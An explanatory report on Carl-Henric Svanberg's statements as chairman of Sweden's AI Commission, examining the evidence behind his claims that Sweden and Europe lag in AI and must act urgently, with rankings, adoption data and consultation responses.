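# Carl-Henric Svanberg's public remarks on Swedish and European AI competitiveness, 2023–2025

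## Who Svanberg is and where he spoke about AI

Carl-Henric Svanberg is a Swedish industrialist who ran the telecoms company Ericsson and later chaired the oil company BP and the truck maker AB Volvo. In December 2023 the Swedish government made him chairman of its AI Commission, a temporary committee set up to propose ways to strengthen the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Sweden. The Commission delivered its main report, "The AI Commission's Roadmap for Sweden" (the Roadmap), with 75 proposals, on 26 November 2024. In public Svanberg argued that Sweden had fallen behind in AI and that its politicians had to act at once. The Roadmap described Europe as having fallen behind too.

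### Career and business ties

Svanberg has a master's degree in applied physics from Linköping University and a bachelor's degree in business administration from Uppsala. According to *Carl-Henric Svanberg*, a biography from the European Round Table for Industry, he began his career at the engineering group ASEA (now ABB) and the security company Securitas. He then became chief executive of the lock maker Assa Abloy and turned it from a small domestic firm into a global one, mostly by buying other companies. He ran Ericsson from 2003 to 2009. He took over during a telecoms slump in which the company shrank from 107,000 to 47,000 employees, and led it while operators were building 3G networks and the earliest versions of 4G.

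Svanberg chaired BP from 2010 to 2018, including during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon rig explosion and oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He became chairman of AB Volvo in 2012. AB Volvo announced that he would not stand for re-election at the annual meeting of 27 March 2024, so he chaired both the company and the AI Commission for more than three months. He spoke about AI from his experience running large industrial companies, and none of his posts was at an AI developer.

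He had made a similar argument before about mobile networks. From 2018 to 2022 he chaired the European Round Table for Industry, which ERT (2022) describes as a forum of 60 members, including chief executives and chairs of large European companies. In his farewell essay as chair, *How does Europe chart its course in the World*, Svanberg (2022) warned that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China. He wrote that 41 of the world's 100 most valuable companies had their headquarters in Europe at the start of the century, but only 15 did by 2021. He added that Europeans had pioneered GSM, the mobile standard of the 1990s, but that Europe now lagged far behind in 5G. He asked policymakers to harmonise rules across the EU and to work to build public trust in new technology.

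The essay does not mention AI, but it makes the same basic argument as his later remarks, that Europe once led, has lost its place, and needs politicians to remove the obstacles to regaining it. This consistency suggests that he is sincere. But he held this view before he joined the AI Commission, so the fact that he has held it for years is not evidence about AI in particular.

### The AI Commission

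Swedish governments prepare many of their larger reforms through committees of inquiry. The government appoints a chair and members for a limited time and gives them written terms of reference, called a directive. The committee investigates and submits its proposals, usually as a volume in the official series SOU. Agencies, universities and associations then comment in a consultation round (*remiss*), and the government decides what to take forward. The committee cannot legislate or spend money. Each year the government reports to parliament on the work of all its committees. *Kommittéberättelse* (Regeringen [the Government], 2024) covers 2023.

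Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson promised an AI commission in his statement of government policy in September 2023. Two months later, a member of parliament was still asking where it was, in a written question to Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration (Riksdagen, *AI-kommissionen*). The government appointed the commission while EU negotiators were still in marathon talks on the AI Act, and they reached an agreement that weekend. TechSverige, the technology companies' trade association, contrasted the rush in Brussels with the delay in Stockholm in its comment *Ketchup effect for AI?* (2023), but admitted that this was a simplification. People were therefore already complaining about slow politicians, as Svanberg later would, before he held his first meeting.

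The government set out the task in directive 2023:164, Regeringen's *Förstärkt AI-förmåga i Sverige* (2023) ("Strengthened AI capability in Sweden"), which it adopted on 7 December 2023. It wanted analysis and proposals in these fields:

- higher education, research and digital infrastructure for AI
- Sweden's part in shaping international rules, above all through the EU
- the use of AI in public administration
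- venture capital and innovation
- security, and the protection of democratic processes against undue influence

The Commission was also to help find a niche in which Sweden could become an important partner for other countries. It could not make proposals about the school system. It had to assess what each proposal would cost the state, municipalities, regions and companies, and suggest how to fund any added cost to the state. The deadline was 1 July 2025.

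The government took it for granted that Sweden should use more AI, and cited an estimate by the Agency for Digital Government that full use of existing AI in public administration would be worth about 140 billion kronor a year.

Besides Svanberg, the government appointed ten members to the AI Commission, who are listed in the cover letter to its Roadmap (AI Commission, 2024). Several worked in AI or digital technology. Fredrik Heintz is a professor of computer science who had long argued that Sweden needed a comprehensive and powerful AI strategy (Linköping University, 2023). Martin Svensson heads AI Sweden, a partnership of companies, universities and public bodies that works to speed up the use of AI. Nicklas Berild Lundblad was a head of public policy at Google's AI company DeepMind. Sara Mazur came from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a large private funder of Swedish research.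 The others were the information security specialist Anne-Marie Eklund Löwinder, the union president Ulrika Lindstrand, Professor Sylvia Schwaag Serger, the editor Mathias Sundin, and Olof Hernell and Marcus Matteby, who both ran digital or IT departments.

The Commission added seven "high-level experts" of its own choosing at its first meeting, on 26 January 2024. Two were the chief executives of companies that Svanberg had led or was leading: Börje Ekholm of Ericsson and Martin Lundstedt of AB Volvo. Mats Granryd was director general of GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and chairman of the state power company Vattenfall. Magnus Tyreman had been head of the consultancy McKinsey in Europe, and Katarina Areskoug had headed the European Commission's office in Sweden. Katrin Westling Palm ran the Swedish Tax Agency, and Nils Öberg ran the Swedish Social Insurance Agency.

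All seven signed the Roadmap, and several of their organisations stood to gain from it. The Commission asked for better conditions for building telecoms networks, which Ericsson supplies. It also proposed that the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency lead a shared AI infrastructure for the public sector. Swedish committees often include people from the organisations that a reform will affect, because they know the practical obstacles, and the Commission published every name. Still, agreement inside such a group is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders. The same caution applies to the 2025 consultation round, in which Ericsson welcomed a Roadmap that its chief executive had signed.

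By its own count, the Commission held five full-day meetings, 23 digital ones, and more than 200 meetings with over 150 organisations and other interested parties. It delivered the Roadmap seven months early, but still had to complete the formal assessment of consequences that the rules for committees require. In February 2025 it therefore submitted a supplementary report, SOU 2025:12, with the Roadmap reprinted as an annex. In it, the Commission explained that many of the 75 proposals needed further inquiry before they could take precise form, so its assessment was only an overview (AI-kommissionen, 2025). The Commission's assignment ended with this report.

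### His public statements, December 2023 to February 2025

Svanberg first appeared as chairman at a press conference on 8 December 2023, beside Kristersson and Slottner. AI Sweden's *Swedish Government establishes new AI commission* (2023) summarises the message of the occasion as Sweden needing to do more. The summary covers all three speakers and does not quote Svanberg, so it does not establish what he himself said. It also came from an organisation whose managing director had just joined the Commission.

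Svanberg's earliest remarks in the record are from a press statement of 26 January 2024, in which AI-kommissionen presented the high-level experts to the Swedish media. He said that the experts would add current, operational experience of AI from both business and public administration, and that creating a "Swedish way" (*svensk väg*) with AI required people to work together across boundaries from the very beginning. The statement is short and contains nothing about falling behind, but it is one of the most reliable items in the record because it is in Swedish and comes from the Commission itself.

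Svanberg spoke at the Data Innovation Summit in Stockholm, an event for people who work with data and AI in companies and public bodies. Digital Agency Network's *Data Innovation Summit 2024* gives the dates as 24–25 April 2024. He talked on stage with Kye Andersson, co-founder of a company called Canucci. Hyperight, the organiser, quotes one sentence from him in its notice of the conversation, *Future Outlook on AI*, in which he calls the present "unbelievably exciting times" that people will look back on decades later. The notice also mentions the idea that AI is "potentially bigger than fire", but Hyperight attributes it only to "some", and nothing links it to Svanberg.

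Six months later he previewed the Commission's findings for researchers and industry at Academia and Industry Days, held on 24–25 October 2024. The organiser was WASP, a Swedish research programme in AI and autonomous systems that trains several hundred doctoral students. Svanberg shared the stage with Danica Kragic, a professor at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology and co-director of the programme. WASP quotes only one sentence from him: "We need vision, leadership and courage." It then describes Sweden's strengths, including trust in authorities and responsible handling of data. This passage reads like a paraphrase of his talk, and he wrote about trust in similar terms a month later, but WASP does not attribute it to him. The audience was friendly, as Heintz co-directs the programme's graduate school and Mazur was also listed as a speaker.

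The fullest statements date from 26 November 2024, when the Commission published the Roadmap. Svanberg handed it to Slottner at a press conference, and the two then joined Kristersson at a seminar at the Stockholm School of Economics, according to the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government*. The slides from the press conference, published by AI-kommissionen (2024), consist of Swedish keywords. One reads, in translation, "It is moving fast – we are behind – danger in delay". Another lists what was different from earlier technological shifts: a late start, no leading Swedish technology companies, and Europe's quick regulation. The slides show the order of the argument and its slogans, but they are the Commission's and do not record what Svanberg added aloud.

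Svanberg alone signed the foreword to the Roadmap, and it is the best source for his reasoning. He compares AI with the railway, electricity and the telephone, and concedes that neither a government nor a commission can draw up a grand plan for how people should use it. The state can, in his metaphor, provide traffic rules, fuel and targets. The exact wording of the English edition may not be reliable. The translator explains that it was produced with AI and machine translation and "fairly minimal human post-editing", and the caption under the chairman's portrait misspells his first name. The Swedish text in SOU 2025:12 is the better source for checking specific phrases.

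On the same day, the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* printed his opinion piece (the DN article), which made the case to the general public. Ericsson's *AI Commission delivers urgent roadmap to Swedish Government* (2024), a news item from the company he once led, includes long extracts in English. In them Svanberg says that Sweden is lagging behind, that the government could launch many of the measures immediately, and that there is "danger in delay". He also says that the country has what it needs to recover, citing its positive attitude to new technology and its ability to collaborate. The translation seems sound where it can be checked, since "danger in delay" literally translates *fara vid dröjsmål*, the phrase on the slides. But Ericsson chose the extracts, and it put telecoms near the top of its own account of the Roadmap.

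Further quotations in Computer Weekly's *Swedish commission delivers roadmap to drive artificial intelligence reforms* probably do not come from a separate interview, though they appear to. Svanberg makes largely the same points there as in the DN article, in slightly different words. For instance, measures "designed to be taken quickly" in Ericsson's item are "designed for fast uptake" in Computer Weekly. Two remarks are more telling, one about the early delivery and one about avoiding unnecessary delay in further inquiries, because Ericsson's item gives them as the writer's paraphrase while Computer Weekly quotes them as Svanberg's speech.

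Tyreman's remarks changed in the same way. Stockholm School of Economics' *Sweden must act urgently to close the AI gap, says new report* describes Europe's lag in cloud technology, software and connectivity in the school's own words, but Computer Weekly presents the passage as a quotation from Tyreman. The magazine most likely reworded these two texts, or press releases they were based on.

Computer Weekly also reports that Svanberg blamed Sweden's fall in the rankings on too little AI activity and investment by the public and private sectors. Ericsson's extracts mention the fall but not that explanation. Without the Swedish text of the DN article to support it, the explanation should not be attributed to him. The opening of the Computer Weekly article is also unreliable. It says the government endorsed the Roadmap and a large rise in spending, but the article later says that Slottner's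 ministry had not yet reviewed the proposals.

Svanberg presented the Roadmap again on 19 February 2025, in a half-hour session on the main stage of the Join Sweden Summit, hosted by Business Sweden, the country's trade and investment promotion body. He appeared with executives from Ericsson, from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and from the quantum computer maker IonQ. Business Sweden's programme entry, *Leading the way in AI and Digitalisation*, lists him as the current chairman of Volvo, although he had left eleven months earlier. It also describes Sweden as "a global leader in digital advancement", whereas Svanberg had spent the autumn telling Swedes that they were behind. Business Sweden wrote the phrase to attract investors, and it is no sign that he had changed his mind.

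## The claim that Sweden and Europe are behind

Svanberg makes the claim briefly and gives few figures. The DN article states that Sweden is lagging behind. According to Ericsson, Svanberg adds that the country has dropped significantly in international rankings of AI capability. In his foreword to the AI Commission's Roadmap, he concedes that Sweden does not yet lead in AI "but is rather lagging behind". He says that in earlier technological shifts Swedes often founded new companies early, and some of these grew to lead the world, but he sees nothing like that yet in AI.

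AI-kommissionen's press-conference slides list ways the AI shift differs from earlier shifts. Two of these, the late start and the lack of Swedish technology leaders, describe a lag. Another, Europe's fast regulation, is a possible cause of a lag and relates to Svanberg's objection to regulating early. A slide headed "Sweden is slipping behind" shows the country's places in the Global AI Index, and another states that Sweden has fallen behind in building 5G networks. Apart from the line on regulation, these texts contain little from Svanberg about Europe. The statement that the EU lags comes from the Commission's own chapters.

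A country can be behind in building AI, in using it or in governing it. Svanberg's remark about missing world-leading companies concerns building, and his call for political action concerns governing. The Commission also wrote that Sweden had to get better at using AI, and quickly. The evidence differs considerably between the three, and the index that he and the Commission relied on combines them.

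### What the Global AI Index measures

Tortoise Media, a British news company, ranks countries by their capacity in AI. According to its announcement of the 2024 edition in Security Informed, some indicators measure a country's total capacity, such as the number of AI companies, and others measure capacity relative to population or the size of the economy. Tortoise combines the indicators into a weighted score and gives the top country 100 points. In an annex to the Roadmap, the AI Commission gives Sweden's results in the seven areas of the 2024 edition.

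| Area | Examples of what Tortoise counts | Sweden's place | Sweden's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government strategy | A national strategy, earmarked money, measurable targets | 57 | 23 |
| Development | Patents, contributions to open-source software | 30 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | Supercomputers, trade in chip materials, download speeds | 21 | 26 |
| Research | Publications, conference papers, university rankings | 19 | 8 |
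| Commercialisation | AI companies, start-ups, access to capital | 18 | 12 |
| Talent | Recent graduates, self-described AI specialists on LinkedIn | 15 | 17 |
| Operating environment | Public trust in AI, data protection law, cost of work visas | 5 | 88 |

Sweden came 25th of 83 countries overall and fifth for operating environment. Italy came first in that category, which the Commission attributes to public trust in AI, the way Italy applies the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), cheap visas for technology workers, good security scores and Italy's signature on an open data charter. Tortoise treats the GDPR as a model, but the Commission complained that Swedish practice under it makes data hard to share, and its slides list fast European regulation as a handicap. Sweden's fifth place therefore rests partly on European rules of the kind the Commission thought were holding the country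 back.

Tortoise bases its government strategy score largely on a checklist, which includes whether a country has a ministry responsible for AI, a strategy signed at the highest level and a way to follow up its initiatives. It also counts public investment, which is difficult to add up in Sweden because agencies, municipalities and regions each spend their own money. TechSverige's *AI development soars, Sweden plummets* points out that only two of the 25 highest-ranked countries did worse than Sweden on government strategy. One was Switzerland, which came 64th on that measure and 12th overall. The Swiss result shows that a country can have strong AI capacity without a full national strategy, so Sweden's 57th place does not explain its weaker results elsewhere. That ranking is decent evidence, though, that Swedish governments had not organised their AI policy as many others had.

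### The fall from 17th to 25th

The Commission's chart starts with Sweden in 15th place in 2020. Sweden was 17th in 2023 and 25th in 2024, a fall of eight places, although TechSverige wrote seven. A few months earlier, TechSverige's board had reported in *AI power for renewed global competitiveness* (2024) that Sweden ranked 17th of 62 countries in 2023.

Sweden's ranks in the two editions, 17th and 25th, are hard to compare because Tortoise widened the index from 62 countries to 83. As a share of the countries ranked, Sweden moved only from the top 27 per cent to the top 30 per cent, but this comparison is also unreliable because it depends on where the added countries ranked. If all 21 ranked below Sweden, it fell to 25th among the original 62, which is the top 40 per cent. If eight ranked above it, Sweden was still 17th among the original group. The first case is probably nearer the truth,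 since an index of AI capacity is likely to have started with the countries that had most of it.

Tortoise also changed its method in 2024. It made less allowance for countries' size, on the grounds that AI favours large economies, and small countries generally fell as a result. The Commission admits this and tries to separate the effect by comparing Sweden with its neighbours. Finland fell five places and Denmark six, although both are smaller than Sweden and should have been hurt more by the change. The comparison is reasonable and suggests that two or three places of Sweden's eight-place fall need another explanation.

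Even those places represent only a small difference in points. Denmark, Sweden and Norway ranked 22nd, 25th and 26th, but each scored 16 after rounding. Switzerland, 13 places above Sweden, scored 20. When scores are this close, a small change in one indicator can move a country several places. Sweden's rank had "dropped significantly", but that phrase poorly describes how AI in Sweden had changed from one year to the next. The gap between Sweden and tenth place, which required 24 points, is better evidence of a weakness than the fall in rank. The president of IVA, the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences, was surprised to see Sweden in 25th place and hoped for a marked climb in the next edition, but added that such rankings should be treated with caution.

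The 2025 edition, published in *The Observer*, changed the index's scope again. African Manager's *Tunisia drops to 85th place in Global AI Index* lists 93 countries and 108 indicators. *Global AI Index 2025*, a summary by the Slovenian IT company Comland, places Sweden in a group of leading European countries that runs "through to 20th place" but doesn't give its exact rank. If Sweden did reach the top 20, it regained at least five of the eight places it had lost, but the same caution applies to this rise as to the earlier fall.

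### The United States, China and the rest of Europe

Neither the United States nor China appears in Svanberg's foreword, on the slides or in the extracts that Ericsson translated from the DN article. He had warned in his 2022 essay that Europe was losing ground to both, but it was not about AI. According to Computer Weekly, he called on Sweden to "close the AI gap". The same phrase is in the headline of the Stockholm School of Economics' news item on the Roadmap, so the magazine may have taken it from there.

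Magnus Tyreman, the former McKinsey executive in the Commission's expert group, chairs the board of the Stockholm School of Economics. He told the school that Sweden was ahead of many parts of Europe but "far behind the United States and China in AI". The school went further in its own text, writing that Sweden and Europe were falling "further and further behind" and that the Commission had concluded that AI was the area where they trailed most. The introduction to the Roadmap says more mildly that the EU "tends to lag behind in AI".

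For that remark the AI Commission relied on the Draghi report, in which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, examined for the European Commission in 2024 why Europe's economy was losing ground. The Swedish Commission illustrated the point with cloud computing, the renting of computing power and software over the internet. It described American and Chinese dominance of that market as almost total, and added that companies from the two countries owned the ten largest AI platforms in the EU. (The English edition runs cloud services and AI platforms together, though they are different markets.)

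The Commission concluded that Sweden and Europe should build some capability of their own, because dependence is risky. This is in tension with its other conclusion, that they need continued access to American platforms. The Commission also regretted that some AI services had reached Europe late, or not at all, because of EU rules. Foreign ownership of the platforms is good evidence that Europe is behind in building AI, but weak evidence about its use of AI, since a Swedish company can rent an American model. A finding about the EU as a whole also does not show where Sweden stands within it.

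The index does support Tyreman on the size of the gap. The United States had 100 points in 2024, China 54 and Sweden 16. Much of this gap reflects the countries' sizes, but the Commission also names Singapore, the United States and Israel as the top three on the size-adjusted indicators alone. China is not among them, so its lead over Sweden depends more on its scale. Singapore and Israel, which are also small countries, came third and ninth overall, which weakens the argument that Sweden is behind because it is small.

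Sweden ranked in the upper half of European countries. The Commission wrote that it ranked "as low as 10th place" in the EU, while Tyreman described the same position as ahead of many parts of Europe. IVA's president counted 11 European countries above Sweden, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which are outside the EU. The Commission was troubled that Finland and Denmark ranked higher. They are the fairest comparisons because they are also rich Nordic countries under EU rules. Finland scored 19 points overall and was well ahead in development, with 13 points to Sweden's 5. Denmark was level with Sweden on overall points but behind Sweden in research, talent and commercialisation.

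### Building AI

Sweden's 5 points for development are the figure in the index that best supports Svanberg's complaint about missing technology leaders. *GII 2025 results* (2025), from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, ranked Sweden second in the world for innovation overall, ahead of the United States. Sweden's strength in other technologies had not led to comparably high numbers of AI patents or open-source contributions by 2024.

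The evidence on companies is less negative. Sweden came 18th for commercialisation, ahead of the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark. Statistics Sweden, the national statistics office, reported in May 2026 that Swedish firms ranked high internationally in developing AI solutions in-house (summarised in its *Artificial Intelligence in Sweden (AISE)*). Svanberg's point about "no technology leaders" still stands, because a manufacturer that writes an AI system for its own factory does not become a world-leading AI company, but that claim is narrower than "behind in AI".

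Sweden was middling in computing capacity in 2024. It scored 26 points for infrastructure, within a point of Denmark and Norway but behind Finland's 33. The tenth-placed country scored 35. Tortoise based the measure mainly on the list of the world's 500 most powerful computers and on trade in semiconductor materials, so it leaves out computing power that companies rent abroad. The Commission proposed more public computing power and Swedish co-financing of an AI Factory, an EU scheme that gives smaller companies heavily subsidised access to supercomputers and expert help. NAISS, the body that provides supercomputers to Swedish researchers, agreed entirely with the Commission's conclusions, and its representative Erik Lindahl said it was already working with the EU's supercomputing body to secure such a factory (NAISS's *The AI Commission*). NAISS stood to benefit from the proposals, since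 more money for computing would help it do its job.

### Using AI

The claim is weakest on companies' use of AI. The share of Swedish firms with at least ten employees that used some form of AI rose from 25.2 per cent in 2024 to 35.0 per cent in 2025, according to Statistics Sweden's *ICT usage in enterprises, 2025*. Eurostat's comparison for 2025, as summarised in Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), puts Denmark first at 42 per cent, Finland second at 37.8 and Sweden third, against an EU average of 20. When Svanberg told Swedes in 2024, the year of the Roadmap, that they were behind, the share of Swedish firms using AI was already higher than the EU average a year later.

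The share of companies using AI reached 59 per cent in Denmark in 2026, according to official figures reported in B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) shows a rise of 17 percentage points in a year, the same as Denmark's. Sweden's 35 per cent is from 2025, so comparing it directly with these figures would be unfair. Sweden would need to reach about 52 per cent in 2026 to match its neighbours' rise.

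A firm counts as a user even if only a few of its staff use AI, so the share of firms using it does not measure how much of their work involves it. Sweden compares less well in surveys of employees. Gullström (2026), in *Sverige är trea i EU på AI*, reports a survey by the consultancy PwC of 49,364 employees in 48 countries, 1,055 of them in Sweden. Some 52 per cent of the Swedes had used AI at work in the past year, against 64 per cent globally, and 13 per cent used it daily, against 22. The gap was smaller for use at home, at 75 per cent against 80. PwC concludes that poor access to tools, little encouragement from managers and unclear guidelines at work are holding people back. This fits Svanberg's description, in his foreword, of AI spreading through Sweden in a "somewhat disorganised, scattered manner", and Statistics Sweden's finding that a significant share of the firms using AI had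 no clearly defined purpose for it.

Attitudes are harder to interpret. The consultancy EY placed Sweden in the lowest of three groups in its 2026 survey of 23 markets, according to the trade publication IT-Branschen. Only 37 per cent of Swedes felt comfortable with AI, compared with 49 per cent globally, and six in ten had no training in it. This seems inconsistent with Sweden's fifth place for operating environment, which Tortoise based partly on public trust in AI. But EY also put Finland and the United Kingdom in the lowest group. The United Kingdom came fourth in the 2025 index, and more than half of Finnish firms use AI, so a country can evidently do well even if its public is wary.

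Wide use of AI has not yet produced a clear economic gain. In June 2026 Konjunkturinstitutet, the government's economic forecasting institute, examined the Swedish industries that had used AI most and found it too early to tell whether AI had significantly affected productivity. Gullström (2026), in *Forskaren*, quotes the former corporate executive Petra von Rohr, who sees wide use "but no efficiency yet" and says this is because employees gain nothing by making their own jobs unnecessary.

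The evidence from the rest of Europe is more hopeful. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a working paper for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, Colajanni (2026) finds that AI adoption and labour productivity are correlated across European countries, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. The paper's fixed-effects regression removes differences that stay constant over time, but it cannot by itself rule out that businesses already becoming more productive are the ones that adopt AI. The two findings are compatible, and neither shows that Sweden is behind, but they mean that its high place in Eurostat's table does not prove a competitive advantage.

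### Governing AI

The evidence best supported Svanberg's claim about politics. In 2024 Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway each had almost twice Sweden's points for government strategy, and the AI Commission reported that the lack of political leadership was among the strongest messages from its meetings. The Commission expected Sweden to meet many of the checklist's criteria as soon as the government adopted a strategy and clarified responsibilities. It set a target of reaching the top ten by 2030, both for government strategy and for the overall index.

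In February 2026, the government presented an AI strategy that aims to put Sweden among the world's top ten countries in AI, IT-Branschen reports. In the accompanying action plan, the government states that the measures, most of them decided in 2025, address large parts of the Commission's proposals. The strategy should itself raise Sweden's place in the Tortoise ranking, which gives points for having one. The Commission had warned that climbing the rankings was "not an end in itself".

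## Why he said there was no time to wait

Svanberg argued for acting at once in "We've done it before", the foreword to the Roadmap, and the Commission's slides outline the same steps in keywords. He needed a separate argument for urgency because a country that is behind in a technology can choose to wait, let others make the early mistakes, and buy the technology once it is cheaper and better understood.

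### The steps of the argument

Svanberg began with the size of the change. AI-kommissionen wrote on the slides that AI would change everything, as railways, electricity and the telephone did 150 years ago, and asked how Swedes had thought then. He was a little more careful in the foreword, writing that AI "in human hands" creates the conditions for fundamental improvements to society.

He also writes that the pace of change makes it impossible to "stand aside and wait for total and complete knowledge", and that a country has to find its bearings along the way, establish principles and a direction, and then act.

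He also says that cooperation and compromise between different interests have given Sweden an "almost unique ability to adapt society", often in response to new technology. The slides credit trust and "the good conversation" (*det goda samtalet*).

Finally, he writes that AI becomes a threat if Swedes watch the change from the sidelines, and an opportunity only if they use it with self-confidence, pool their resources and set clear rules. In its introduction, the AI Commission more bluntly calls a passive and reactive approach "the worst and most risky option", because it would leave Sweden's future in the hands of others.

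The Commission adds that the harm from delay would build gradually and that few people would notice it at first, a point Svanberg does not make in the foreword. Companies would find it harder to compete, jobs would come under pressure and incomes would grow more slowly. The public sector would then struggle to meet its obligations, and people would become less trusting and less willing to pay tax.

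This may be right, but it is hard to test because the Commission predicts no visible damage in the early years, so the case depends on forecasts. In SOU 2025:12, AI-kommissionen cites an estimate by Implement Consulting Group that full use of generative AI would raise Sweden's annual GDP by about 9 per cent within ten years, but by only 2 per cent if Sweden delays. Google, which sells AI services, commissioned the estimate. The Commission admits that it cannot say exactly how its proposals correspond to the assumptions behind such figures. Gullström reported no measurable productivity gain by November 2026, which neither refutes nor supports a ten-year forecast.

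### The early delivery

Svanberg writes in the foreword that the Commission asked to bring its report forward because of the pace of change. On the slides, "danger in delay" appears directly above "hence our early report". The Commission also writes in SOU 2025:12 that it saw weak political leadership as one of the biggest problems and hoped an early report would help remedy it.

In AI Sweden's *The Swedish Government's AI Commission submits its final report* (2024), Martin Svensson, the Commission member who heads AI Sweden, says that delivering the report ahead of schedule emphasises that Sweden must take urgent action. Delivering early made sense, since a committee that tells politicians to act quickly is more convincing if it has worked quickly itself.

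The government moved more slowly than the Commission. It sent the report out for consultation on 4 March 2025, according to the reference date in *Remittering av betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025), a response from Statskontoret, the agency for public management. By then the Commission had already had to write its supplementary report, and more than three of the seven months it had gained by finishing early had passed. The consultation still began almost four months before the report's original deadline.

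Several of the bodies consulted thought the Commission had put too much weight on speed. The trade union SRAT, in its *Remissvar AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025), agreed that Sweden had fallen behind, but objected that the Commission dwelt too much on catching up and had not analysed what AI is supposed to achieve. The report was meant to speed things up, but Internetstiftelsen (2025), the Swedish Internet Foundation, warned that a long list of proposals without a clear order of priority could lead to paralysis.

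In its *Yttrande över SOU 2025:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), Lund University asks where exactly the urgency lies. It finds little detailed evidence for the benefits of such extensive use of AI, or for the dangers of doing without it. It also notes that the Commission cites the Covid emergency to show why Sweden needs more drastic measures. The comparison fits badly with the idea of gradual harm, because a pandemic does visible damage within weeks and everyone can see why haste is necessary.

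KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, sided with the Commission. Its *Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025) stresses the need to address the opportunities and problems quickly and not merely analyse them. However, KTH stood to gain, because the Commission wanted to give 50 million kronor a year to AI and cybersecurity research through Cybercampus Sweden, which is based at KTH.

### Whether the railways are a good guide

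The Commission draws a lesson from Sweden's railways. The state invested heavily in them in the mid-nineteenth century, and the country began to grow from one of the poorest in Europe into a rich one. The Commission writes that Swedes have often invested in the future on an "uncertain evidence base". If politicians had waited for proof, they might have had to wait a long time.

But the railways were chosen as an example after they had succeeded. *AI kommer att ta våra jobb* (Bergh and Wernberg, 2025), an article by two economists in *Dagens Nyheter*, describes a shift that Sweden handled badly. In 1970 Sweden was the fourth richest country in the world, with 2 per cent unemployment. Governments then tried to rescue industrial companies and kept unemployment down through devaluations and a growing public sector. The attempt failed. Real wages stood still between 1975 and 1995, and after the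 crisis of the 1990s the share of adults who were not working rose to 23 per cent. This history supports Svanberg's view that resisting change harms a country, but it also shows that Swedish institutions do not always adapt well.

SRAT agrees with Svanberg that cooperation helped Sweden in the past, and gives much of the credit to the labour market model, in which unions and employers negotiate change. The Commission praised Sweden's tradition of cooperation, but SRAT complains that the Commission gives the two sides little to do beyond attending a discussion.

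The more obvious difficulty is that the leading AI companies are foreign this time, and Svanberg concedes that Sweden has none of its own. The comparison could still hold, because the railway and the telephone were also invented abroad, and Ericsson grew large by making telephones. The government makes this weaker form of the argument in *Sveriges AI-strategi*, writing that the key is how quickly Swedes learn to apply new technology, whoever invented it. It adds that good results in the past do not guarantee success. TechSverige, the technology companies' association, makes the stronger argument in *Debate* (2025), which opens with the claim that Sweden "has led major technology shifts before".

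Ownership still matters, because an American company can raise the price of an AI service or withdraw it, whereas a railway stays where the state built it. In Realtid's *Varningen* (2026), the AI commentator Stefan Wendin warns that Sweden has the talent but may lose the profits when companies abroad commercialise the technology. The Commission answers that most of the value arises where people use AI, so what matters is continued access to foreign services. Svanberg's history therefore gives reasonable support for using AI quickly, but much less reason to expect Sweden to produce another Ericsson.

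### Wernberg's objection

Joakim Wernberg, a researcher at Lund University and the think tank Entreprenörskapsforum, gives a different account of what happens in a technology shift. He wrote *Från IT till AI*, published in June 2025, for the Productivity Commission, another government committee. The report treats digital technology as a general-purpose technology, one with many uses throughout the economy, and AI as the latest stage in its development.

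Nobody knows beforehand how best to use such a technology in a given industry, so companies have to experiment. To benefit, they usually also have to change their organisation, working methods and skills. Unlike the price of the technology, the cost of this learning is unknown, and much of it is invisible. When enough companies reorganise, the structure of the economy changes too. Wernberg concludes that politicians cannot steer the effects of a new technology in advance, even though people demand vigorous political action at just such times.

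Wernberg thinks the main obstacle today is learning, more than the technology itself. Swedish governments used to do well by promoting digital infrastructure early, which helped companies and households adopt new technology widely. He thinks this approach suits the next phase less well. He is doubtful about state subsidies for computing clusters, and he warns against judging Sweden's position by international indexes that measure investment in technology rather than how successfully people use it. The Commission did both things he questions when it asked for more public computing power and used the Global AI Index as its yardstick.

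Svanberg had partly answered this objection before Wernberg made it, by conceding in the foreword that the state cannot plan how people should use AI. His idea of finding one's bearings along the way is also close to what Wernberg means by experimenting. Wernberg's argument also supports Svanberg's case against waiting, because if people learn what AI is good for only by using it, a country that waits for complete knowledge will never get it.

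They disagree about which things to hurry. Wernberg wants many small experiments, cheaper training and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new technology under a regulator's guidance. The Commission also proposed sandboxes, but alongside large programmes lasting for years. Lunds universitet warns that such investments could tie Sweden to one type of AI, the large language models that attracted most attention when the Commission was writing. A failed pilot project is much easier to stop than a ten-year programme, so uncertainty is a better reason to hurry pilots than long programmes. The university's reasoning is close to Wernberg's, and he leads a research group there, so the two should not count as fully independent critics.

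Ekonomistas' *AI Can Make Society Richer* (2026), a column first published in *Dagens Nyheter*, comes to a similar conclusion. It recommends helping people retrain and change jobs, and encouraging competition, instead of slowing the technology through taxes and regulation. This is a case for preparing quickly, though the column contains little about national AI programmes.

### Risk and regulation

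In the foreword, Svanberg asks for "particular vigilance" about manipulation, fragmentation and fake news. The Commission discusses a wider range of risks in the Roadmap, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, terrorists using AI to plan attacks, and public services that stop working when their systems fail. On the slides, it describes AI as often the best countermeasure, which again makes falling behind the greater danger.

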